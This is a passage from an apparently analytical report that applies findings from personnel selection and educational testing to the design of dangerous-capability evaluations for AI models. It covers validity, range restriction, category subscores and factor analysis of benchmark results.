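| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.54 means that about 68% of people who score above average also perform above average. At a validity of 0.33 it is 61%, and at zero it is 50%.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, conclude that these figures favour samples over signs, because methods designed for a particular job mostly did better than tests of general traits. But work samples, the purest kind of sample, lead ability tests by only 0.02, or by 0.10 with the 2023 article's updated estimate of 0.23 for ability tests. Written tests of job knowledge also did better than hands-on work samples.

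Relevance to the job may matter more than a realistic format. The 0.40 for job-knowledge tests comes from 59 studies of tests that matched the job in question. Before any correction, the average validity was 0.31 in those studies and 0.22 across all 164 studies in the same meta-analysis, some of which used tests that had little to do with the job. This is mildly encouraging for written tests of dangerous knowledge. A large reservation is that job-knowledge tests are for people who have already trained for the work and probably acquired the practical skill along with the knowledge. A language model, or a beginner using one, may have the knowledge without the skill.

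### How range restriction hides validity

An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. If it hired those with the best test scores, they differ less on the test than the applicants did, and the correlation between test and performance shrinks. This is range restriction. The standard correction is

*r_c* = *Ur* / √[1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²]

where *r* is the correlation among those hired and *r_c* is the estimate for all applicants. *U* is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants (the usual measure of their spread) divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If *r* is 0.30 and applicants' scores are twice as spread out, *U* is 2 and the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √1.27, or 0.53.

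The formula assumes that the relation between score and performance is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and that the employer selected people on the test itself. Sackett and colleagues show how much the last assumption matters. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of its value among all applicants. *U* is then 1.67, and the formula raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.46.

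Suppose the employer instead hired people based on an interview and tested them only later. The test scores of those hired would be less spread out only to the extent that test and interview scores correlate. If the correlation is 0.5 and the employer hires the top 30% by interview, the standard deviation of test scores falls only to 0.90. *U* is then 1.11, and the formula raises a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.33. Indirect restriction like this strictly needs a more complex formula, but the size of the effect is similar. Sackett and colleagues looked for correlations between different hiring methods and found none much above 0.50.

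### The dispute over correction

Most validity studies are concurrent, which means that researchers test people who already work for the employer and compare their scores with their current performance. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues examined were concurrent. Researchers can't calculate *U* from these studies because they include no applicants. Meta-analysts usually took *U* from the few studies that did test applicants, where range restriction can be large, and applied it to all the studies, including the concurrent ones.

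The effect could be large. A meta-analysis of ability tests in Europe found an average correlation of 0.29 and corrected it to 0.62, partly by using a *U* of 1.61, although 78% of its studies were of current employees. Sackett and colleagues recommend not correcting for range restriction unless there is a sound basis for estimating *U*, though they accept that this will leave some validities a little too low. They say they had used the old approach themselves and taught it to their students.

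Most of the argument since then has been about ability tests. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 comes from Hunter's analysis of 515 studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. Employers in these studies did not use the test scores to hire anyone. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the scores of workers in all the jobs and used their spread as a substitute for the spread among applicants. This gave a *U* of 1.5. Sackett and colleagues argue that restriction this large could occur only if employers had selected people on something nearly equivalent to the test. In 264 later studies that followed the same procedures, *U* was 1.06.

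Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) make the strongest reply, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They point out that the test manual reports a standard deviation for every sample, and that these are smaller than the standard deviation for the working population. In their view this is direct evidence of range restriction, whatever its cause. Employers fire some weak performers and promote some strong ones out of the job, and some of the best candidates turn offers down. Many employers also run concurrent studies on tests they already use for hiring. Ones and Viswesvaran also object to preferring low estimates, because a deliberately conservative estimate is biased.

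In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) adds that an employer can select for cognitive ability without giving an ability test. Education and interview performance partly reflect ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit theirs. Workers in any one job may therefore be more alike in ability than the applicants were.

Both sides cite Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984), who found roughly equal validities in concurrent studies and in studies that tested applicants, which suggests that range restriction is about the same in both. But they also found lower validities where employers had used the test to hire. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, give the figures for ability tests. Validity was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 where employers tested applicants but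 ignored the scores, and 0.26 where they used the scores. This supports the claim that hiring on a test restricts its range more than hiring on something else, but it doesn't show that restriction among current employees is negligible.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged what they took to be a general recommendation against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen (2023) went further than either side and called the use of corrected validities in selection dubious altogether.

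A later reanalysis of Hunter's data also offers a middle position, finding less restriction than Hunter did. The reply to commentaries adjusts the result because applicants for a particular job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce, which gives a *U* of about 1.16. With this value, the formula raises the validity of ability tests in Hunter's studies from 0.36 to about 0.41, well short of 0.51.

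### Job complexity

Critics also object that the old and new figures for ability tests cover different jobs. In Hunter's analysis, the validity of ability tests was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.23 for completely unskilled work. Schmidt and Hunter used the figure for medium-complexity jobs, which make up 62% of jobs in the US economy. Sackett and colleagues' figure of 0.31 covers jobs at every level of complexity. Kulikowski makes this objection, as do Ones and Viswesvaran, and they are right that the two figures are not directly comparable.

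For medium-complexity jobs, the observed correlation was 0.28, which rises to 0.36 after correction for unreliable ratings and to 0.51 after Hunter's correction for range restriction. For all jobs in the older studies, the observed correlation was 0.25, or 0.32 after correction for unreliable ratings. Dropping the range correction therefore accounts for about 0.15 of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31, including all jobs for about 0.04, and adding newer American studies and two European meta-analyses for the last 0.01. Sackett and colleagues defend the broader figure on the grounds that the estimates for other hiring methods also cover all kinds of jobs.

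The small difference matters for AI, though, because discovering software flaws or designing a biological experiment is presumably complex work. Even with no correction for range restriction, ability tests have a validity of 0.36 in medium-complexity jobs, slightly above the 0.33 for work samples. Roth and colleagues found no clear trend with complexity for work samples, so there is no reason to expect them to match ability tests in harder jobs. The selection studies therefore give little support to the idea that a realistic task will predict success at complex work better than a test of general ability. They do support using both, since the two overlap only partly. In Roth and colleagues' data, adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by 0.06.

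### Supervisors as the measure of performance

Nearly all of these figures use supervisors' ratings as the measure of job performance, but supervisors disagree. Estimates of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers range from about 0.52 to 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.26 becomes 0.34 when corrected for this disagreement using the 0.60 estimate, and 0.36 using the 0.52 estimate. Sackett and colleagues generally use 0.60, partly out of caution.

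Dividing by the square root of reliability corrects only for random disagreement. It can't fix an error that supervisors share, such as a tendency to overlook careful work that prevents problems. In their reply to commentaries, Sackett and colleagues concede that ratings may leave out important parts of performance and that psychologists know little about what ratings measure. One commentary had pointed out that ability tests predict accuracy with a handgun better than they predict supervisors' overall ratings. An objective measure isn't necessarily better, as the sewing-machine study may show. Roth and colleagues found almost the same observed validity for work samples whether the criterion was a rating or an objective measure.

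Experts' ratings of how dangerous an AI model is have the same weaknesses, and they too can serve as a criterion only if they are independent of the test. The inflated 0.69 came from studies in which raters knew the scores or had given the test. Similarly, an expert who has seen a model's benchmark results may well rate it as more dangerous because of them, which would make the benchmark look more predictive than it is. OpenAI's risk levels depend partly on its own evaluations, so they cannot be used to validate those evaluations.

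### What carries over to AI models

The methods of personnel selection, and some of its mistakes, are more useful for testing AI models than its validity figures, which do not apply to them. Those figures describe differences among people doing the same job, and AI models differ from one another in different ways and by different amounts.

Comparisons of AI models often have the opposite problem to range restriction, because they include everything from weak old models to the strongest new ones. That makes a correlation look high, much as leaving out the middle third of workers did. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.9 with success in a simulated attack across all the models of the past few years, and the scores of the latest models are only a quarter as spread out. Applying the correction for range restriction in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.46 among the latest models. A developer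 deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one needs the 0.46 figure, while a government deciding which models are too weak to need testing can use the 0.9 figure.

The correction also assumes that the straight-line relation between scores and outcomes continues beyond the data. This is fairly safe for job applicants because employers know roughly what the rejected applicants scored. But the next AI model may score higher than any model so far, and the formula can't show whether the relation between score and danger still holds at that score.

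Small samples are a more serious problem. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that a test's validity varied between workplaces because of subtle differences between jobs. Schmidt and Hunter explain that most of this variation was statistical noise, largely because a typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. An AI comparison may have only ten models. If the correlation among ten independent models is 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the test could be anywhere from useless to excellent.

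The models are also not independent. Several may come from one developer, share training data or be versions of the same system, so ten models may provide only as much information as four or five independent ones. Psychologists could fix their sample-size problem by pooling hundreds of studies of different people, but pooling benchmarks helps much less when the same few models appear in all of them.

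Developers also tune their models to the tests. Applicants practise too, and Sackett and colleagues see the chance to improve through study as an advantage of work samples and knowledge tests. A mechanic who practises gearbox repairs for a test usually becomes better at repairing gearboxes. Training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark might improve the underlying skill, or only performance on tasks in that format. If some developers do more of this than others, the benchmark will partly rank models by how much they were trained for it.

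Another limitation of work samples, according to Schmidt and Hunter, is that employers can use them only with applicants who already know the job. Similarly, models that cannot yet do any part of a task will all score zero on it, so the test cannot show which of them is closest to succeeding. A test of the underlying skills can still distinguish between them, which makes signs useful as an early warning, even if samples turn out to predict better once models can do some of the work.

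Realistic tests can also be validated against the wrong thing. Smith reports that Robertson and Kandola, who reviewed 60 work-sample tests in 1982, found some studies that used one work sample to predict performance on another, usually longer one. In those studies, the median correlation for decision-making exercises was 0.75, compared with 0.28 across the decision-making results in the main review. The reviewers thought such figures were closer to reliability than validity, because they mostly reflect agreement between two similar tests. Likewise, a high correlation between scores on hacking puzzles and on a simulated network may reflect features the two tests share, such as targets that no one is defending.

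The biggest difference is who does the job. If a model carries out a cyber attack by itself, it is the worker, and a simulated attack is a work sample. In the biological case that worries developers most, a person does the laboratory work and the model only assists. A model can write a flawless procedure and still be of little use to a beginner who asks the wrong questions or cannot handle the equipment, so a sample of that work has to include the beginner. The model's answers to written questions, however realistic, are only a sign of how well the work would go.

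## Human test batteries: when category scores add information and when they fail

Many tests of people give several scores. The US armed forces, for example, give recruits a test battery, which is a set of separately scored tests on different subjects. The people using the results must decide whether to act on the separate scores or only on the total, and AI developers face the same choice with their categories. Psychologists have more data for making this choice, because they can test tens of thousands of people, while developers can usually compare only a few dozen models.

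### The case for one general score

In 1981 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Kenneth Pearlman found, in two studies with a combined sample of 400,000 people, that an aptitude test's validity barely changed from job to job, even when the jobs had very different tasks. They called task differences a "red herring" in choosing aptitude tests. Psychologists had traditionally believed that a test could work for one job and fail for another because the jobs involved different tasks. If Schmidt, Hunter and Pearlman were right, the detailed task lists described earlier are of little use for choosing an aptitude test.

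In 1991, Malcolm Ree and James Earles analyzed data on 78,041 Air Force recruits training for 82 jobs. They split the recruits' scores on the military test battery into a general part, the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation among recruits, and the specific parts left over. The general part predicted training grades nearly as well alone as with the specific parts, which raised the correlation by only about 0.02 on average.

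These results are strong evidence against dividing aptitude finely, but they have limits. Ree and Earles measured success by training grades, which are based largely on written tests, according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). The grades may therefore depend more on verbal ability than the job does, and leave out work with equipment. If so, a general score would seem to predict job performance better than it does. A similar analysis of 125 military occupations also found that general ability was consistently the best predictor, but specific abilities improved prediction enough that the analysts recommended the military keep measuring them.

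The 1981 result is also about aptitude, not about what people have learned. The hiring studies showed that tests of job knowledge work better when they match the job. Dangerous-capability tests measure both aptitude and learned knowledge, so the 1981 result doesn't settle whether they need categories.

### Project A: different predictors for different outcomes

The US Army's Project A, a large research programme on selecting soldiers and assigning them to jobs, produced the best-known evidence for separate scores. *Identifying Optimal Predictor Composites and Testing for Generalizability Across Jobs* (McHenry, Wise and Campbell, 1990) describes its data on 4,039 soldiers in nine jobs. Each soldier had 24 predictor scores and, unusually, five scores for job performance, so the researchers could examine which tests predicted which part of the job.

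In a companion paper, McHenry, Hough and others reported the correlations below, averaged over the nine jobs. Each correlation is between an outcome and the best weighted combination of the scores in that row, corrected for range restriction.

| Predictors | Technical skill in own job | General soldiering | Effort and leadership | Personal discipline | Fitness and bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
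| General cognitive ability | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Spatial ability | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Perceptual and motor ability | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Temperament | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The Army's temperament questionnaire predicted discipline and fitness much better than its ability tests did. Adding temperament scores to general cognitive ability scores raised the correlation with discipline from 0.16 to 0.35 but left the correlation with technical skill at 0.63. A single overall performance rating would have hidden most of this difference.

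In the first three rows, though, all three kinds of ability predicted the same two outcomes well and the other three poorly. Project A therefore gives little support for splitting ability into finer parts, but it does support separating what people can do from what they tend to do. The equivalent distinction for AI models is between capability and misalignment, which company frameworks already separate, rather than between biology and cyber attack.

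The study was concurrent, so experience on the job could have affected the soldiers' questionnaire answers as well as their performance.

### Assessment centres: the exercise outweighs the skill

An assessment centre is an event, often lasting a day or more, at which candidates for management jobs complete several exercises, such as a group discussion or a pile of urgent paperwork. Assessors rate each candidate on several skills in each exercise. If the ratings measure those skills, a candidate's leadership rating in the discussion should be similar to their leadership rating in the paperwork exercise, and more similar to it than to their planning rating in the discussion.

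In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher found that assessment centre ratings in three organisations depended more on the exercise than on the skill being rated. In one organisation, ratings of different skills within the same exercise correlated at 0.64 on average, while ratings of the same skill in different exercises correlated at 0.07. Critics replied that the analysis was inappropriate and the three centres unrepresentative. In response, *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* analysed two new sets of data and three that other researchers had published. Exercises influenced ratings more than skills did in all five.

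Lance (2008), in *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that candidates do behave differently from one exercise to another. Someone who leads well in a discussion may lead badly in a written exercise. Another explanation is that assessors form a general impression of how someone did in an exercise and let it influence every rating. If Lance is right, better training for assessors won't produce the intended pattern, because the ratings are already accurate.

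Some evidence suggests that the ratings do reflect skills. *New Evidence On the Construct Validity of Diagnostic Assessment Centers* (Kudisch, Ladd and Dobbins, 1997) found both skill and exercise factors in ratings of 138 business students, though the simple correlations followed the usual pattern. *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* objects that researchers have looked almost entirely at ratings made after each exercise, mainly because their statistical methods require such ratings. Employers can instead average each skill's ratings across all the exercises, which should reduce the effect of any one exercise.

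In *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, Dewberry (2024) considers the matter settled by newer studies that separate the sources of variation in the ratings, including the part due to skills alone. He would abandon the attempt to measure skills this way. Apart from his paper, there is strong evidence that exercises account for more of the variation than skills do, though it is less certain how much skills account for.

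Assessment centres nevertheless predict managers' later performance, so an overall score can be useful to an employer even if the category scores that make it up don't measure what they are named after.

AI testers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they run a model through one simulated attack and score it for planning, tool use and stealth. A model that misunderstands the target at the start will get low scores for all three, and one that breaks in quickly will get high scores. The three scores will correlate because they come from the same run. To measure stealth as a separate capability, the testers need several different attacks, and a model's stealth scores have to be fairly consistent across them.

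### Doctors' cases and school experiments

Medical educators once hoped to measure a doctor's general skill at diagnosis. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka observed physicians working through simulated cases, some with actors as patients. Success on one case poorly predicted success on another, with correlations usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Physicians whom colleagues had picked out as excellent diagnosticians did not clearly outperform the rest. The doctors all worked in broadly the same way, forming a few hypotheses early and testing them, but they differed in how much they knew about the disease in each case.

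Doctors' scores on three or four diagnostic cases poorly predicted how they would do on another, even though "diagnosis" was a reasonable name for a category and every case belonged in it. The same could happen with "vulnerability discovery" or "experimental design".

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, measured how large this problem is in school science, mathematics and two military jobs. In the science study, pupils aged about 10 to 12 did practical experiments, such as testing which paper towel absorbs the most water or which environment sow bugs prefer. Examiners barely disagreed about the marks. The important source of variation was the combination of pupil and task, since some pupils did well with the towels and badly with the bugs, and others did the reverse.

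| People and tasks | Number of people | Share of variation from the person-task combination | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science experiments | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science assessment | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists, engine-room tasks | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
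| Marine riflemen, field tasks | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people, and it equals the correlation between two equivalent versions of the test. If one task has reliability *r*, a test of *k* similar tasks has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.15 and 23 tasks, this is 3.45 / 4.30, or 0.80. The formula reproduces the last column closely except for the Marines, where it gives about 29 tasks instead of 35. The Navy figure is based on only 26 sailors, so it could easily be several tasks too high or too low.

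Choosing tasks that look alike did not solve the problem. In one experiment, pupils had to work out what was inside six "mystery boxes" by connecting circuits to them. Even with tasks this similar, the largest source of error was the combination of pupil and box, meaning that different pupils did well on different boxes.

Part of this variation came from pupils performing differently on different occasions. When 26 pupils did two experiments in May and again in October, the combination of pupil and task accounted for 32% of the variation, and the combination of pupil, task and occasion for another 59%. A pupil might do better with the towels in May but with the bugs in October. Most tests use each task once, so they can't separate these two sources. Shavelson and others reanalysed the data in 1999, in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, and concluded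 that both were large. They warned that sorting tasks into similar groups might therefore not make scores more accurate.

AI testers have an advantage here because they can run a model on the same task 50 times and average the results, which removes the luck of a single attempt. Only testing on more tasks can remove the effect of having chosen that task.

Pupils' scores also depended on the test format. On two of the experiments, pupils averaged 3.90 points out of 6 with a computer simulation and 1.85 with short written questions. The average correlation between any two of the four formats was 0.42. In the 1999 reanalysis, the simulation looked like a better substitute for watching pupils work than it had before, and the reanalysis attributed much of the remaining disagreement to pupils' inconsistency.

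### Haberman's rule

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to decide whether to report a category score. An examiner can estimate a person's true ability in a category from either the category score or the total score. True ability here means the average score the person would get over endless equivalent tests. The category score is worth reporting only if it gives the more accurate estimate.

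The total score can measure ability in one subject more accurately than that subject's own score, because it includes many more questions and so has less noise. Including questions on other subjects makes the total less accurate, but if the subjects are closely related, the reduction in noise outweighs this.

To compare the two, start with the crudest estimate, which gives everyone the average score. Its mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between the estimate and people's true ability. Any useful score removes some of this error, and the fraction it removes is the square of its correlation with true ability. For the category score, this fraction is the score's own reliability, *r_s*. For the total it is

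*ρ*² × *r_x*

where *ρ* is the correlation between true ability in the category and true ability on the whole test, and *r_x* is the reliability of the total. The category score passes if *r_s* is greater than *ρ*²*r_x*.

Suppose a category score has reliability 0.70 and the test's total score has reliability 0.95. The category score then removes 0.70 of the error in estimating the true category score. If the correlation between the true category and total scores is 0.90, the total removes 0.90² × 0.95 = 0.77 of the error, so it gives the better estimate even of the category. If the correlation is 0.80, the total removes 0.80² × 0.95 = 0.61, and the category score is better. The two are equally good at a correlation of about 0.86.

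*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the rule to an American test for trainee primary school teachers. The test has 30 questions in each of four categories.

| Category | Error removed by category score | Error removed by total score | Error removed by both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
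| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics score estimates true ability in its own subject better than the total score does. For science, the total is the better guide, even though science and mathematics are ordinarily considered different subjects and 30 questions is a fair number.

A category with many questions can also fail. In a reading test for ten-year-olds, 55 questions on the meaning of words had a reliability of 0.85, and 18 on comprehension had a reliability of 0.59. The total score removed 0.87 of the error for the first category and 0.78 for the second, more than each category's own score did, so neither passed. The 55 questions made up most of the test, so the total measured almost the same thing as they did, with slightly less noise.

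### How often real tests pass

*When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) applied the rule to 25 tests already in use. In 16 of them, no category score passed, although several of these tests reported such scores to test takers. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per category, and even then only some categories passed. In simulations, a category generally needed about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other categories below about 0.85 to pass.

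Expert judgment had not prevented these failures. A committee designing iSkills, a test of computer and information literacy, identified seven areas of performance, but test takers' answers showed a single factor, so the test reports only one score. Wainer, Sheehan and Wang compared two ways of dividing a test for teachers, one into seven subjects and the other into ten skills. They called the questions "fiercely unidimensional" and concluded that any division would give essentially the same information, so the choice discussed earlier, between dividing by domain and dividing by ability, makes no difference for such a test.

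Test makers had built most of these tests to measure one thing and divided them into categories afterwards, often because schools or candidates wanted more detail. A test designed from the start to measure separate abilities should do better. One example is a trial version of a North Carolina computer-skills test, on which three of four category scores passed.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer an approximation for checking a planned division in advance:

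ratio = 1.15 + 0.51*r*₁ − 0.67*r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the category score and *r*₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, after correction for noise in both. A ratio above 1 means that the category score beats the total. On an exam for doctors in training, two of six categories passed Haberman's rule. One passed easily, with a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of only 0.41 with the rest of the test. On a public-health exam, two of six categories passed narrowly, but the equation gives them ratios of 0.99 and 0.98, just below 1. The equation is therefore a good first check but too rough for borderline cases.

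A category score that passes the rule contains reliable information of its own, but that information may not help predict anything outside the test. For educational tests, Sinharay and colleagues found little evidence on whether it does, apart from one unpublished study in which category scores on a psychology exam correlated with the number of courses students had taken in the matching areas.

Developers can rule out some useless categories without any data on real-world harm. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) proves a limit on how much a category score can improve a forecast based on the total score. The limit depends on the part of the category score that the total does not predict. The extra share of the variation in outcomes that the category score explains cannot exceed the reliability of that part. If that reliability is 0.10, adding the category score can explain at most another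 10% of the variation, whatever the outcome is.

### How many tasks a category needs

Combining Haberman's rule with the formula for adding tasks gives a minimum size for a category. The table is based on an assumed reliability of 0.95 for the total score and two single-task reliabilities from the school data, 0.15 for the science experiments and 0.32 for the California assessment.

| True correlation between category and total | Reliability the category must exceed | Tasks needed if one task has reliability 0.15 | Tasks needed if one task has reliability 0.32 |
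|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 19 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 35 | 13 |

The more a category overlaps with general ability, the more tasks it needs to measure anything separate from it. Dividing "cyber" into finer skills makes this harder, because finer categories contain fewer tasks and probably correlate more closely with one another. The skill groups in Google DeepMind's cyber test have roughly 9 to 16 tasks each, which would be enough if the skills were fairly distinct but too few for most of the other cases in the table.

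Scores from small categories can mislead decisions about individuals. Sinharay and colleagues made three short versions of the teachers' test, each with ten questions on mathematics and ten on science. The total score on one version predicted the science score on another better (a correlation of 0.50) than the science score did (0.42). Of the 6,035 people in roughly the bottom quarter for science on the first version, 34% scored above that level on the second and 49% on the third. A developer who decides from ten tasks that a model is weak in some dangerous skill could be wrong about as often.

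Ten tasks can be enough for a reliable score when a category is very narrow. One well-known personality questionnaire has 30 scales of eight questions each, and their reliability averages 0.75. But each scale covers a single trait, such as anxiety, while a subject like mathematics includes algebra, geometry and many other topics. A narrow set of similar hacking puzzles could likewise give a reliable score that is a poor measure of skill at other kinds of hacking.

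The figures for people don't transfer directly to AI models, because reliability, like validity, depends on how much those tested differ. A few tasks may be enough to rank a mix of old and new models. Recent, strong models differ less from one another, while the noise from the choice of tasks may stay as large. Halving the spread in true ability quadruples the number of tasks needed for the same reliability. On the California assessment, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would then take about 34 tasks instead of about 8.

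The rule is also hard to apply to a small group of models. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method treats estimated reliabilities and correlations as exact. With thousands of candidates, this matters little except in close cases. With ten independent models, an observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. In the worked example above, the category score passes at one end of that range and fails at the other.

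### Getting more from the same tasks

When a category's score fails to add information, test developers can merge the category with a related one. For example, Sinharay and colleagues suggest combining "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into one physics score. The combined score is less noisy because it draws on more questions, but its label is broader.

Another remedy is to combine the category score with the total, as in the last column of the teachers' table. Suppose a candidate scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, and slightly below average overall. The estimate of her true mathematics level is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the best combination of the two. In Sinharay's survey, such combined scores added value more often than plain category scores did.

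An AI developer could likewise reduce the noise in a biology score by moving it part of the way towards what the model's general score predicts. But this is risky in a safety test, because a separate category is supposed to catch a model with one unusual, dangerous skill, and the adjustment would make that model look more ordinary. A developer could use the adjusted score as the best estimate and still investigate any large gap between the measured biology score and the predicted one.

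Testers can also base category scores on the types of wrong answer people give, rather than on the content of the questions. *Constructing Subscores That Add Validity* describes a reading test taken by 625 pupils aged about 8 to 11, from which the researchers made three scores of this kind. All three were reliable and added information to the total, including for predicting which pupils would fall short of proficiency on a statewide test. AI testers could try the same method, since they usually have full records of what a model did. Two models that each fail 30 of 50 hacking tasks get the same total, but one may fail by mistyping commands, which better tools might fix in a week, and the other by never finding the security flaw.

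## Correlations among AI benchmarks: one general factor or several

An AI model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding, reading and history too. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Their scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated, and he proposed that one general ability explained this. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is the standard way to estimate how many separate abilities a set of scores reflects.

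### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis treats a score as a mixture of something the tests share and something peculiar to one test. If the tests share a single ability, or factor, a model's score on test *j* is

*x_j* = *λ_j g* + *e_j*

*g* is the model's general ability, and *λ_j* is the test's loading, or how strongly the test depends on that ability. The remainder, *e_j*, contains noise and any skill that only this test requires. If the scores are standardised and the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores explained by *g*, here 81% and 64%.

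Analysts can't observe *g*, so they estimate each test's loading from the correlations between tests. Suppose a third test has a loading of 0.6, so it correlates at 0.54 with the first test and 0.48 with the second. The first two tests correlate at 0.72. From these three correlations alone, an analyst can calculate 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81 and take the square root to recover the first test's loading, 0.9. With more tests, usually no set of loadings reproduces every correlation exactly, so software finds the closest fit.

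If there are several unrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. Suppose every cyber test loads at 0.8 on general ability and 0.5 on a separate cyber ability, while every biology test loads at 0.8 on general ability and 0.5 on a separate biology ability. Two cyber tests then correlate at 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, but a cyber test and a biology test correlate at only 0.64. Tests in a real category should likewise correlate more strongly with each other than with tests in other categories.

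### Deciding how many factors to keep

Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each dimension accounts for, in units of one test's variance. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, which is 73% of the total, and the other nine are 0.3 each.

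Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor explains more variation than a single test does. The rule keeps too many factors, since the largest eigenvalue in pure noise is also above 1. Parallel analysis instead compares each eigenvalue with what noise would produce. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a typical version. The analyst generates 500 tables of random numbers, each with as many models and tests as the real data, and calculates their eigenvalues. The first factor stays if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The analyst then compares the second factor's eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues from the random tables, and so on until a factor fails.

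*AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six domains of creative work and found one dominant factor. The first eigenvalue was 4.89, or 81.5% of the variation, well above the threshold of 1.53 from random tables. The other five eigenvalues add up to 1.11.

### Studies of AI benchmarks

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which chooses the number of factors by weighing fit against simplicity, gave three: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is skill at predicting the next word of a text. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The fit was poor by the usual standards, though a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in nearly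 the same way. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored above 3 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample, 591 models from a public leaderboard after near-duplicates were removed. Ilić and Gignac sorted 12 tests into four categories from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The four-category model failed because it fitted the data only with negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, though Ilić and Gignac note that the method gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. In their final model, a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, and the reading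 and knowledge tests shared a weaker factor. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people.

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a general factor might only reflect size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, checked this with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on subjects such as logic, dates and sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. To adjust for size, Kearns predicted each task's scores from the models' number of parameters and correlated what was left over, which lowered the average to 0.48. Size explains part of the pattern, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on many others. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six after it, though the sixth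 only narrowly qualified.

In Kearns's plain factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in scores. In the preferred version, which includes model size and rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100%, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The rescaling seems to account for most of this change, because a version that rescaled the scores but left out size gave 41% and 37%. Kearns instead attributes the change to separating size from ability.

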